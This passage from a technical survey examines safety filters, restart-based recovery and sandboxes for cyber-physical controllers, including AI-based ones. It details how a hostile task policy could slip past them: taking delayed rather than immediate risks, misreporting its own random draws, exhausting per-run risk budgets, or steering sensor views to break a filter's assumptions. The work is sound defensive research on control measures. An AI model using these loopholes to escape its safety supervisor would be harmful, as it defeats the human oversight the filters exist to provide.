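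In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) assume that the intruder controls the whole computer, including the operating system and every control program. Their guarantee relies on physical inertia. Even under fully hostile control, a machine needs some time to get from a safe state to an unsafe one, and the computer can be restarted from a clean copy of the software before then.

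### Simplex, and the trouble with sharing a computer

The design builds on the *Simplex architecture*, an early form of safety filter. Simplex uses a complex, unverified controller as its task policy and a simple, verified *safety controller* as its fallback. A decision module switches to the fallback when the system gets close to an unsafe state. Engineers have used Simplex in pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars.

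Early versions ran all three parts as programs on one operating system. According to *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018), this protects only against mistakes in the complex controller's own logic. If the operating system crashes, the safety controller stops too, and an intruder with administrator rights can rewrite it. Full isolation takes two circuit boards. Giving each part its own processor core isn't enough, because a fault in a highly privileged core can change the power and clock settings of the whole chip.

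A variant called System-Level Simplex therefore moves the safety controller and the switch to separate hardware. S3A, the secure version that Mohan and colleagues built for a laboratory pendulum, also uses that hardware to detect intrusions. Control programs take almost the same time in every cycle, so injected code causes a noticeable delay, and the prototype could detect changes as small as 0.6 microseconds. If an intruder evades the detector, the separate switch still protects the machine. The detector would be of little use against a task policy that was hostile from the start, since the engineers would have recorded that policy's timing as normal.

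Jagtap and colleagues run everything on one processor, which a watchdog timer restarts when the safety software misses a deadline. They assume that a fault may stop the safety controller but never change how it behaves while running. This assumption is reasonable for many bugs, but an intruder can violate it.

### The restart cycle

Abdi and colleagues also use a single main computer but add a small separate timer. Each cycle begins with a restart, in which the computer reloads all its software from read-only memory. All external connections, including the network, stay off except the links to the sensors and actuators. During this *secure execution interval*, the safety controller steers the machine, and a second program calculates how long the machine could survive under hostile control.

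That program sends the result to the timer, which is the *hardware root of trust*, a component that the rest of the design relies on and that an intruder cannot reach. The prototype used a cheap microcontroller wired to the main board's restart pin. The timer accepts one value after each restart, then ignores messages until it fires. The computer opens its connections and hands control to the main controller only after the timer is running. From then on, the design treats the main controller as hostile whether or not an attack has occurred, so it doesn't need to detect attacks.

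If the machine is too close to danger, the program finds no safe restart time. The connections then stay off, and the safety controller keeps steering until the machine is far enough from danger.

### Three conditions for a safe restart time

Let $x$ be the current state, $\delta$ the time until the next restart and $T_r$ the time the restart takes. During the restart the actuators hold their last command, which may be a hostile one, so the machine has to survive for $W = \delta + T_r$. Write $A_t(x)$ for the reachable set after $t$ seconds under any commands the actuators accept, and $B_s(Y)$ for the reachable set after the safety controller has steered for $s$ seconds from somewhere in the set $Y$. Finally, let $F$ be the failure set and $\Omega$ a safe set that the machine never leaves under the safety controller. A restart time is safe if, for some recovery time $T_\alpha$,

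1. $A_t(x)$ avoids $F$ for all $0 \le t \le W$,
2. $B_s(A_W(x))$ avoids $F$ for all $0 \le s \le T_\alpha$,
3. $B_{T_\alpha}(A_W(x))$ lies inside $\Omega$.

The conditions cover all future time in three consecutive periods. Until the restart is complete, nothing the intruder does can cause a failure. The safety controller then takes over and, if the machine is outside $\Omega$, brings it into $\Omega$ within $T_\alpha$ without a failure on the way. From then on, it can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The main controller regains control only when the conditions hold again from the newly measured state, so the same argument applies to every cycle.

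The designers obtain $\Omega$ by approximating the machine with linear equations and computing a matrix $P$ for which $x^\top P x$ always shrinks under the safety controller. A state with $x^\top P x < 1$ therefore stays in the region where this inequality holds, and the designers choose $P$ so that this region lies outside $F$.

The earlier example of the cart shows how much room the conditions demand. Suppose the cart can accelerate as hard as it can brake, at 5 metres per second squared. If it starts at speed $v$ and an intruder accelerates it for the whole time $W$, it stops short of a wall at distance $p$ only if

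$$\frac{v^2}{10} + 2vW + 5W^2 \le p.$$

From a standstill 10 metres away, this allows $W = 1.41$ seconds. The prototype's main board needed 0.39 seconds to restart, which leaves 1.02 seconds for the main controller to run. At the same distance, the controller may run for only 0.19 seconds at 5 metres per second and not at all at 8 metres per second, although a filter that checks every action would accept the higher speed.

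The conditions stated by Abdi and colleagues cover every command but don't account for disturbances. If the restart took a tenth of a second longer than measured, the cart that began from a standstill could hit the wall at 3.8 metres per second. If the restart took the measured time but the brakes slowed the cart at 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, it could hit the wall at 3.2 metres per second.

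### Results for a helicopter and a warehouse

Abdi and colleagues applied the method to a bench-mounted model helicopter lifted by two fans and to a simulated warehouse. The helicopter's fans must not touch the surface beneath them, and the warehouse's temperature must stay between 20 and 30 °C.

| | Model helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time until the next restart | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
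| Duration of a restart | 0.39 s (measured) | 10 s (assumed) |
| Share of time the main controller runs | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The warehouse's longest window is about an hour and three quarters, because even heaters at full power warm the room slowly. The helicopter can crash within seconds, and its window is even shorter when it is low or already falling. The availability figures are averages weighted toward the states the machine visits often. Even with the longest window, the restart alone would limit the helicopter's main controller to running 76% of the time.

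The experimenters then ran four emulated attacks on the control hardware, each starting after the break-in had succeeded. One killed the helicopter's main controller at a random moment, and another replaced its sensor readings inside the software. The helicopter stayed safe both times, but the false readings slowed its progress, and they slowed it more when they began earlier in the cycle. The third attack turned off the fans immediately after each isolated interval. The helicopter never hit the surface, but it spent most of its time restarting or recovering and made no progress along its path. The fourth attack ran both warehouse heaters while it was 45 °C outside, and the computer restarted before the room passed 30 °C.

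Four attacks is a small sample, but the guarantee doesn't depend on them. They mainly test whether the hardware implements the calculation. The third attack is the most informative about adversarial policies because the attacker acts as soon as it gains control.

### A policy that returns with every restart

A task policy can also be hostile without a break-in. If it is part of the stored software, every restart brings it back. Abdi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the stored software may contain bugs and vulnerabilities, but nothing malicious.

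Suppose also that the engineers move the safety controller, the restart-time calculation and the timer to a second board that has its own software and its own connection to the sensors, and can cut the policy off from the actuators. This affects the original assumptions as follows.

| Assumption in the original design | With a hostile policy and a separate safety board |
|---|---|
| The stored software contains nothing malicious | Fails for the policy, but must still hold for the safety board |
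| Nobody can change the stored software | Holds, and preserves the hostile policy too |
| The attacker cannot reach the timer | Holds if only the safety board can set it |
| Sensors report correctly and actuators obey | Holds only if the policy can neither alter the readings nor deceive or damage the devices |
| Software is trustworthy while external connections are off | Fails for the policy, but the safety board no longer depends on it |
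| The attacker may control all software on the main computer once connections open | Covers everything the policy can command |

The guarantee of physical safety still holds if the installed policy is itself adversarial. The three conditions already allow for the worst commands from the first instant of the window, whether they come from an intruder or from the policy.

On the original single computer, whether the guarantee holds against a hostile policy would depend on what runs during the isolated interval. The prototype starts its main control programs only after the safety controller has finished, so a hostile policy that consisted only of numbers read by those programs would be inactive while the computer set the timer. If any of the policy's own code ran during start-up, neither the safety controller nor the calculation of the restart time could be trusted, and the timer would enforce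 whatever time it received.

Restarting removes intruders, however, but it doesn't help against an adversarial policy, because the restart reloads that policy. The machine stays safe because the second board regularly takes control, which it can do without a restart. Skipping the restart would extend the main controller's turn from 1.02 to 1.41 seconds for the cart at a standstill. The board could also check each action before it reached the actuators, which would make the design an ordinary safety filter on separate hardware and permit higher speeds near the wall. Restarts would still be useful for removing other intruders so that an honest policy could resume control.

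The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the system does any useful work. The helicopter's controller is available 64.3% of the time, so an adversary who hijacks it steers for that share of the time. As in the third attack, the helicopter could spend all its time being driven towards the surface and rescued. The warehouse's owner loses less, since they mostly want the room kept between 20 and 30 °C, though the energy bill might be enormous.

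Repeated rescues could also wear out the motors, just as repeated hard braking wears out the brakes in a system with an ordinary safety filter. If a cycle took five seconds, the safety controller would have to rescue the helicopter more than 17,000 times a day, perhaps with the fans near full power each time. To keep the proof valid, operators would have to measure the wear and shorten the windows to match, or disconnect the policy after a certain number of rescues.

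An ordinary intruder can sometimes return in a similar way. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019), which concerns web servers, points out that a compromised server can alter storage that survives a restart, and a fresh copy may be compromised again as soon as it reads that data. Keeping a clean program in read-only memory is therefore not enough if the program trusts files that the previous session could write.

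### Designs that need the attacker to take time

For machines too fast for a calculated window, Abdi and colleagues consider restarting at fixed intervals without a guarantee. If an attacker has probability $q$ of causing damage within one interval, the probability of damage within $k$ intervals is

$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

Restarting helps when an attack usually takes longer than one interval to prepare. It can also increase the risk. In one of the paper's examples, the danger is greatest either soon after start-up or much later, and frequent restarts repeat the early danger so often that the total risk rises for a time. A hostile policy needs no preparation. If it can cause damage within one interval, $q$ is close to 1 and restarting achieves almost nothing. The prototype also shuffled the order and timing of programs after each restart to make a repeat break-in harder, but this fails against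 a hostile policy for the same reason.

Later work on calculated windows mostly keeps the safety guarantee and tries to reduce its overhead. In *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*, Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018) do the calculation in advance. They nest an inner set inside a larger safe set and find a time within which no permitted command can take the machine from the inner set out of the larger one. After each restart, the safety controller acts only if the machine has left the inner set, and it keeps control until the machine returns.

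For a simulated quadrotor, the time was 0.37 seconds, of which the software refresh took 0.1. Even that much required protected hardware to limit the main controller to about a fifteenth of the available torque for roll and pitch, and a hundredth for yaw, while the safety controller kept the full range. Such limits work against any policy, hostile or not, but they also restrict an honest one. The quadrotor stayed inside its safe set when simulated attackers switched off the propellers or tried to fly it elsewhere. The calculation did not yet include disturbances or modelling errors.

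The design guarantees successful missions only if attacks are not persistent. *Software Rejuvenation Under Persistent Attacks in Constrained Environments* (Romagnoli, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) explains that a drone receives its next target over the network, but if an attack pushes it away every time it connects, it may never get close enough to the current target to accept the next one. The paper's recovery mode connects very briefly after each refresh, receives a new target and refreshes again before an attack can take effect. In simulation, this let a quadrotor land while under persistent attack. The method assumes that every refresh is followed by a clean period long enough to receive a message, but there is no clean period if the policy is hostile as soon as it loads.

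*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) compares several recovery designs on a simulated car following another. The computer acts ten times a second, and an attacker tries to close the gap between the cars.

| Design | Steps in one attack cycle | Share of the cycle under trusted control |
|---|---|---|
| Timed restart with a safety controller | 3 hijacked, 1 restarting, 1 under the safety controller | 20% |
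| Timed restart without a safety controller (YOLO) | 5 hijacked, 5 restarting | 0% |
| Restart after a crash | 3 hijacked, 1 restarting, 2 normal | 33% |
| Restoration from a backup after a crash (BFT++) | 2 hijacked, 2 restoring, 4 normal | 50% |

All four designs kept the cars far enough apart. YOLO did so without any trusted control because the car slows down by itself while its computer is off. The two designs triggered by a crash appear to do better because they spend more time under normal control, but they rely on the break-in causing a crash. BFT++, for example, runs differently built copies of the controller so that an exploit that works on one will crash another. A hostile policy doesn't need an exploit, so nothing crashes and recovery never starts. Even if recovery did start, the adversary would again control the "normal" steps. The timed designs don't rely on a crash, since their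 analysis treats the main controller as hijacked whenever it is on.

Some machines can tolerate leaving the safe set briefly. For these, Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues replace the strict requirement to stay inside it with a damage budget, which limits how far and how long the machine may be outside (*An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee*, 2022). They test this on the sideways motion of a simulated Boeing 747. However, the budget applies to each attack separately. A policy that attacks after every recovery could use it up repeatedly, so the total damage would have no limit unless the designers also limited the number of attacks.

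The problem of repeated attacks also arises when many machines affect one another. Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a system of connected rooms whose temperature controllers an attacker may hijack in any order or all at once. Let the system start with a safety margin of at least $c$, let $T_i$ be the time that controller $i$ needs to recover, and let $\rho_i$ be a negative number that bounds how fast its hijacking can reduce the margin. The system survives an attack in which each controller falls at most once if

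$$c + \sum_i \rho_i T_i \ge 0.$$

With a margin of 10 units, for example, the system could survive one controller that reduces the margin by 2 units a minute for three minutes and another that reduces it by 1 unit a minute for four. The order doesn't matter because the losses add up.

The system has to rebuild its margin before it can survive another attack. The proof assumes that the attacker waits long enough for this and that the ordinary controllers do the rebuilding. Both assumptions fail if one of those controllers is hostile and resumes its attack as soon as it restarts. Abdi and colleagues' design needs neither assumption, because the safety controller rebuilds the margin and the main controller has to wait until it has finished.

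## Sandboxes that bound the probability of failure

The filter theorem requires a limit on every disturbance, but many realistic models of noise have no limit. If the strength of gusts follows a bell curve, there is always some chance of a gust that pushes the drone into the wall, so no controller can rule out a crash. Designers can still guarantee that a crash is improbable, but this guarantee is harder to keep against an adversarial policy, because the policy decides how often to take a small risk.

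*Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) offers a guarantee of this kind with a design called *Safe-visor*. The design combines a *safety advisor*, which is a fallback policy, with a *supervisor*, which decides at each step whether the task policy's action or the advisor's reaches the machine. The word "sandbox" comes from computer security, where it means an enclosure for untrusted software. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) extends the design and says that it should prevent both accidental and malicious harm.

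### The advisor, the supervisor and the acceptance rule

The designers choose a run length of $H$ steps and a tolerance $\delta$, the highest probability of failure they will accept over the whole run. They divide the safe states into small cells and add one extra state that stands for failure. A model of the noise gives the probability $T(x'|x,u)$ that action $u$ takes the system from cell $x$ to cell $x'$.

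The advisor comes from a calculation that works backwards from the end of the run. Let $V_n(x)$ be the lowest probability of failure within $n$ steps that any controller can achieve from $x$. It is always 1 in the failure state. Elsewhere $V_0(x) = 0$ and

$$V_{n+1}(x) = \min_{u}\ \sum_{x'} T(x'|x,u)\,V_n(x').$$

The advisor always picks the action that attains this minimum. The Hamilton-Jacobi filter uses a similar recursion, but with the most harmful disturbance instead of an average over disturbances.

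At step $k$ the supervisor accepts the task policy's action $u$ only if

$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}(1-r_j)\;\times\;\Big(1-\sum_{x'} T(x'|x_k,u)\,V_{H-k-1}(x')\Big)\;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

Here $r_j$ is the probability, judged at step $j$, that the action at that step would lead directly to failure. The product on the left accounts for the steps already taken, and the factor in brackets is the probability of surviving the proposed action and the rest of the run if the advisor takes over immediately afterwards. If the inequality fails, the machine receives the advisor's action instead.

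Suppose the advisor could keep a system safe with certainty, the tolerance is 1%, and the task policy keeps proposing an action with a 0.1% chance of immediate failure. The supervisor accepts the action ten times, because $0.999^{10}$ is just above 0.99, and rejects it from then on. Surviving the first ten doesn't restore the allowance, because the tolerance applies to the whole run.

Because the cells only approximate a continuous machine, Zhong and colleagues require the machine's output to stay close to the finite model's with at least a given probability at each step. The supervisor first rejects any action that would violate this requirement. The shortfall accumulates over time, so at 99% per step, the guarantee after 100 steps could be no better than 37%. Their longer examples therefore require the outputs to stay close with certainty. The number of cells is another obstacle. For a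 system of two cars, a simplified model needed 101 states and about 1.5 megabytes of memory, while the full model would have needed a million states and about 149 terabytes.

### What happened in simulation and in flight

The designers tested Safe-visor with controllers that were mostly useless or harmful. The first two rows of the table each summarize a million simulated runs, and the other rows each summarize 100,000.

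| System and requirement | Tolerance | Length of run | Controller's actions accepted | Successful runs without sandbox | Successful runs with sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room stays between 19 and 21 °C | 1% | 40 steps (6 hours) | 19% | 0% | 99.02% |
| Traffic density stays below a limit | 0.05% | 8,186 steps (13.6 hours) | 8.5% | 0% | 99.958% |
| Car closes a gap without leaving a set range | 10% | 8 steps to close the gap | 27% | 56% | at least 90% |
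| Motor keeps its speed and current in range | 0.1% | 21,000 steps (7 minutes) | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| Quadrotor stays within 0.5 m of a moving vehicle, per axis | 1% | 600 steps (1 minute) | 70% | 0% | 100% |

The room experiment comes closest to testing an adversary. The room started at 19.01 °C with −1 °C outside, and the controller always commanded the heater to be off, which is the fastest way to cool the room. The failure rate was 0.82% with the advisor alone and 0.98% with the sandboxed controller, just inside the tolerance. The other controllers acted at random, followed a fixed pattern or came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and none of them searched for weaknesses in the supervisor. The motor experiment had no failures in 100,000 runs, which puts the failure rate below about 0.003% with 95% confidence, but only for the controller tested.

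*Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022), the source of the quadrotor example, adds a second player with its own inputs. In the example, this player is the ground vehicle, which may accelerate to shake off the quadrotor and may see the quadrotor's choice before making its own. The advisor now minimizes the probability of failure under the vehicle's most harmful response, and the supervisor assumes that response in both factors of its rule. The stated guarantee covers any strategy of the vehicle, but it applies to each horizontal axis separately, so the total risk of leaving the permitted area may reach 2%.

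The simulated vehicle moved at random, because the most harmful strategy was too hard to compute. Zhong and colleagues also used a controller trained by reinforcement learning to fly a real quadrotor above a vehicle that drove in a clover pattern. The quadrotor left the permitted area without the sandbox and stayed inside with it. But the supervisor accepted only 2.5% of the controller's actions on one axis and 8% on the other, and the advisor supplied the rest. The controller had been trained on a model that didn't match the real quadrotor.

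### A gap in the proof for arbitrary controllers

All three papers claim that the bound holds for an arbitrary controller. They argue that whatever the controller does, the sandboxed system follows some policy in the finite model. Its probability of survival is a nested sum over all the paths the noise could produce. Replacing each inner sum with its smallest possible value leaves a product along a single path, and this product has the same form as the left side of the acceptance rule. If the supervisor keeps the product at $1-\delta$ or more on every path, the probability of survival is also at least $1-\delta$.

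But the supervisor enforces the inequality only when it accepts an action. When it rejects one, the advisor acts, and the advisor's best action may also fall short of $1-\delta$.

Suppose a robot may cross a patch of ice. With probability 1% it starts to slide, and a sliding robot always falls off a ledge one step later. Otherwise it reaches firm ground, where the advisor can keep it safe forever. With a tolerance of 1%, the supervisor accepts the crossing because the future factor is exactly 0.99. If the robot reaches firm ground, the product for the past is still 1, because the crossing could not have led immediately to failure. The supervisor therefore accepts every later crossing too. Over 100 crossings, the robot falls with a probability of about 63%.

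The rule counts the risk of failing at the next step, but not the risk of entering a state that leads to failure later. The limit works as intended for a policy that takes only immediate risks, but an adversarial policy could choose delayed ones instead.

The simplest version of Safe-visor has a condition that limits the damage. Zhong and colleagues choose the length of the run so that the advisor's own probability of failure is at most $\delta$ from every state outside the failure set. This excludes the sliding robot, for which no advisor can do anything. The rule then limits the immediate risks up to and including the last accepted action to $\delta$ in total, and the advisor adds at most $\delta$ afterwards. The probability of failure in the finite model is therefore at most

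$$1-(1-\delta)^2 \approx 2\delta,$$

for every task policy. For the heated room, this argument supports a limit of 1.99% instead of 1%. The two more general versions state no such condition for every state, and there the excess can be as large as in the example of the ice.

### Limits on each step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) describes a *probabilistic shield*, which computes the risk of each available action and blocks those that are much riskier than the safest one. The shield does not limit the total probability of failure. The paper introduces the threshold as a limit on added risk, but its formal definition uses a ratio. At a threshold of 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest achievable risk, so if the safest action has a 10% risk, the shield also permits one with 20%. At least one action always remains available,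 even when every choice is dangerous.

The shield calculates the risk of an action by assuming that the safest choices follow it. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that "a sequence of bad choices" may lead to a violation with high probability. They consider assuming the worst later choices instead, which would cover a hostile policy but could leave the learner with no permitted action in some states.

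Suppose a shield permits an added risk of 0.1% at each step, and the safest action carries no risk. Over 1,000 steps, a policy that takes the permitted risk once every hundred steps has about a 1% chance of failing, while one that takes it at every step has about a 63% chance. Both policies obey the shield. The limit on each step's risk holds for every policy, but the probability of failure over the whole run stays low only if the policy rarely takes the permitted risk. A 1% risk budget for the whole run would stop the second policy after ten such risks.

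Step-by-step limits are still useful for a learner whose reward favours safety. Jansen and colleagues tested theirs on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the learner loses points if a ghost catches it. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observation and looked ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the share of games won during training rose from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it rose only from 1% to 7%, because looking ten steps ahead did not keep the learner from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

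Budgets for a whole run have a similar problem at a larger scale, because each new run starts with a full budget. If a policy uses up a 1% tolerance in every six-hour run, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after 69 runs, or about 17 days. Most ordinary policies would leave much of the tolerance unused. Designers facing an adversarial policy have to set the budget for the machine's whole service life and divide it among the runs.

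### A budget that follows every possible outcome

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total in a way that also accounts for delayed failures. The shield stores a remaining budget $y$, which starts at the tolerance $\delta$. Along with each action, the policy assigns a new budget $v(x')$ to every state that could come next. No state may receive less than an upper bound on the lowest failure probability achievable from there, so a failed state always has a budget of 1. The shield permits the choice only if

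$$\sum_{x'} T(x'|x,u)\,v(x') \le y.$$

The expected budget therefore never rises. Since every failed run ends with a budget of 1, the probability of failure can't exceed the expected budget, and so

$$P(\text{failure by step } k) \;\le\; E[y_k] \;\le\; y_0 = \delta.$$

This holds for every policy that obeys the shield, because the condition applies separately to each choice the policy makes.

On the ice, the sliding state must receive a budget of 1, since failure is certain from there. The condition for the first crossing is $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99\,v \le 0.01$, so the budget $v$ for firm ground must be 0. The robot may cross once, but even if it arrives safely it may not cross again, because the first crossing used the whole budget.

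Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield admits every policy that meets the tolerance, provided it uses the exact lowest risks and has all the relevant information about the state.

An adversarial policy could still undermine the premise that its random choices follow the probabilities it reports. When a policy chooses at random among actions, the shield applies its condition to the average over that choice. With a budget of 0.5%, for example, the shield might let a policy toss a fair coin to decide between crossing the ice and waiting. If the policy tosses the coin itself, it can report that the coin is fair and cross every time, which doubles the risk. The shield has to make the random draw itself, or at least get it from a source the policy can't control.

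### When the probabilities are uncertain

So far the transition probabilities $T$ have been exact, but in practice engineers estimate them. Suppose the true chance of sliding is 0.1%. The robot then has a 37% chance of never sliding in 1,000 test crossings. If it never slides, a shield that uses the observed frequency as the true probability would treat the ice as harmless and allow any number of crossings.

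Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimate with an interval and require the budget condition to hold for the worst probabilities inside the intervals. The width of an interval depends on the number of samples and on how many transitions share the permitted chance of error. If 1,000 transitions share a 5% chance that any interval is wrong, the upper limit on the probability of a slide is about 1.05% after 1,000 crossings without one, so a shield with a budget of 1% would block even one crossing. After 10,000 such crossings, the limit falls to about 0.11%, and the robot may cross nine times.

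No amount of sampling can prove that an unseen transition is impossible. The method must therefore also assume either that the engineers know which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability.

The experiments used a media-streaming task, Pac-Man and a grid with bombs, with up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever there was enough data to build them. Shields based on plain estimates often fell short of that level with small or moderate amounts of data, although the learners using them often earned high rewards. The learners were adaptive but were not trying to cause failures. Each test used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the assurance for robust shields depends on the proof.

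That proof covers every compliant policy, including one that responds to the shield's errors, as long as the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. The probabilities may change during the run within those limits, so the proof still holds if a policy wears out the brakes, provided the intervals allow for worn brakes. The samples come from simulating every action in every state, so they don't depend on which actions the task policy tends to choose. However, the simulator must match the real system.

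Unlike the tolerance, the 95% confidence in the experiments concerns the data collection, which happens once, before the machine goes into service. If one of the intervals is wrong, it stays wrong in every run, and an adversarial policy can return to the same error each time.

### Probabilistic invariant sets

Engineers can relax invariance in the same way. In one common definition, a set is a *probabilistic invariant set* if, from every state in it, some controller can keep the system inside for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. As with the safe sets in earlier sections, this guarantees only that a suitable controller exists. A filter still has to limit the task policy accordingly, for instance with a budget. If the definition covers only one step, the guarantee weakens over time, as with any per-step limit.

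When engineers learn such a set from data, its guarantee depends on how they collected the data. If they record many runs of one policy and choose a set that 99% of new runs would stay inside, the 99% is an average over runs with the same policy and the same mix of starting states. Error margins calibrated on recorded runs have the same limitation. The 99% figure would still hold if the system always left the set from a small region that accounts for 1% of the starts, but a policy that heads for that region would fail nearly every time. A bound for every policy has to hold in the worst state and for every action the filter permits, so the data must cover actions that the recorded policy never took.

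## Filters that rely on learned perception

Proofs about safety filters usually refer to the system's true state, but a working filter has only an estimate of it. In many robots, a neural network produces this estimate from camera images, and a small change to an image can cause a large change in the estimate. Falsified measurements can leave a filter inactive when it needs to act. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests in which a drone with an ordinary filter left its permitted area. Unintentional errors can also cause failures, as when the cart hit the wall because its distance estimate was a metre too high.

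A filter that can't know the exact state can instead check each action against every state that the measurements allow.

### Safety judged by what is known

In the worst-case version of the filter theorem by Hsu and colleagues, the information state is the set of all states the system might be in. This set counts as a failure if it contains even one failure state. The filter approves an action only if the fallback would succeed from every state that could result.

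The robot in the unmapped building, for example, must always be able to stop within floor it has confirmed to be empty. With the cart's brakes and 2.5 metres of visible floor, it may drive at up to 5 metres per second. The proof works because the confirmed floor never shrinks, so a stopping path available now will still be available at the next step, whatever the robot discovers.

Besides correct perception, this requires that the robot knows its own position and dynamics exactly and that nothing in the building moves. An earlier filter of this kind, in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019), also assumes perfect sensing and a static world. The filter in *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (Paudel, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) accepts commands from any controller and uses two barrier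 functions, one to keep the robot away from mapped obstacles and one to keep it out of unexplored space.

If people can step out from behind a corner, floor that was empty a moment ago may now be occupied. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter for this case that treats hidden areas as if they contained a pursuer. It checks that the robot would see the pursuer before a collision became unavoidable.

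### GUARDIAN

The unmapped building is a favourable case because the robot's knowledge only grows. When a neural network estimates the state from each image separately, an ambiguous image may follow a clear one and suddenly expand the set of possible states. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents a filter that can keep the system safe through such jumps even if an adversary alters every image, provided the alterations stay within a known bound.

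Let $y_k$ be the true image and $\tilde y_k$ the one that arrives, with no pixel changed by more than $\epsilon$. The true image then lies somewhere in the range of images within $\epsilon$ of $\tilde y_k$. *Neural network verification* calculates limits $\underline{x}_k$ and $\overline{x}_k$ that the network's output cannot cross for any image in that range. The method used here, called CROWN, does this without trying individual images, by enclosing the output between two linear functions of the input. Even on an unaltered image the network may err by up to $e$, which the designers determine after training. The true state therefore lies in the set

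$$X_k = [\,\underline{x}_k - e,\ \overline{x}_k + e\,].$$

The filter applies the Hamilton-Jacobi value function $V$ to the whole set. It computes

$$\Phi(X_k,u) = \min_{s \in X_k}\ \min_{d \in D}\ V\big(f(s,u,d)\big)$$

and passes the proposed action if the result is at least zero. Otherwise it executes the action $u^*$ that makes $\Phi$ as large as possible.

The guarantee needs two further assumptions. The first is that near the boundary of the safe set, one direction of control is safe for all the states in question. The theory covers machines with a single control input, such as a rudder, so steering further one way must never lower $V$ for any of those states. The second is that the set $X_k$ is small enough that, whenever the filter rejects an action, each state in $X_k$ is either near the boundary, where the common safe direction exists, or so far inside that no action could take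 the machine out of the safe set in one step. Designers can check the first assumption in advance, but the second only at runtime.

Under these assumptions, a system that starts in the largest safe set $\Omega$ never leaves it. The proof goes one step at a time. If the filter passes an action, that action is safe for every state in $X_k$, including the true one. If the filter intervenes, there may be no action that is safe for the whole set, so $\Phi(X_k,u^*)$ may be negative. But the true state is in $\Omega$, so some action $u^\dagger$ would keep it there. Suppose, for example, that steering right helps in every state in $X_k$. The filter then steers as far right as possible, which is at least as good for the true state as $u^\dagger$, so the system stays in $\Omega$ even though the filter never identifies the true state.

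Rober and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, with the runway's edges 10 metres from its centreline. The network estimated position and heading from images of 8 by 16 pixels. With perturbations of up to 0.021 per pixel, the aircraft stayed on the runway only with the filter. Each step took about 0.03 seconds to compute, within the 0.1 seconds available. Between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, the set $X_k$ extended beyond the safe set, and the filter commanded a full right turn. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 trajectories consistent with the images, and all stayed on the runway.

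They then compared GUARDIAN with three barrier-function filters on a one-dimensional system that must stay between −1 and 1. According to the sensor's formula, a measurement error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.4 near the lower edge but only about 0.02 near the upper edge. GUARDIAN kept a wide margin at the lower edge and a narrow one at the upper. Two of the other filters were more cautious than necessary, and the third crossed the lower edge. With an error of 0.2, one of these three could find no valid action and the other two no longer guaranteed the original safe set. GUARDIAN's own guarantee holds here as long as $X_k$ does not reach both edges at once, because the filter could not then determine which way to steer.

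The theorem puts no condition on the action the task policy proposes. However, the size of $X_k$ depends on the camera's view, which the policy influences by moving the machine. An adversarial policy could therefore make the second assumption fail even if the image perturbations stay within their bound.

### When GUARDIAN's assumptions fail

If a perturbation exceeds $\epsilon$, the true image lies outside the range the verification covered. The true state may then lie outside $X_k$, and the filter may approve an action that is safe for every state it considered but not for the true one. All of GUARDIAN's experiments keep the perturbation within the assumed bound, so they don't measure how quickly safety declines beyond it.

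When a position error exceeds its bound by a known distance, engineers can calculate the harm, as in the cart example. But the bound in GUARDIAN applies to pixels, and verification up to $\epsilon$ doesn't limit how far the estimate moves when the pixel error is slightly larger than $\epsilon$. Designers could choose a larger $\epsilon$, but that enlarges $X_k$ and makes the second assumption harder to satisfy.

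In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) give evidence that safety violations can still occur when such a set is wrong. They trained a network to predict the set of states that could have produced each estimate from a car's vision system, and passed the riskiest of these states to the controller. They tested this correction in 45 simulated driving scenarios, some in rain or fog, that had all ended in a safety violation without it. The correction prevented the violation in 33 scenarios and lengthened the journey by 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining violations to sets that left out states they should have contained. Like the race-car tests, these tests did not include an adversary.

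Obstacle avoidance often violates the assumption of a common safe direction. If a robot might be slightly left or right of an obstacle's centre, the best way to steer depends on which side it is on. Rober, Jia and How (2026) show in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that GUARDIAN allows some collisions in this situation and often fails to get past the obstacle in time.

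Their alternative, the DMR-CBF, is a barrier filter that considers the whole set $X$ only for the part of the condition that the action cannot influence. For a system $\dot x = a(x) + B(x)u$ with estimate $\hat x$, it requires

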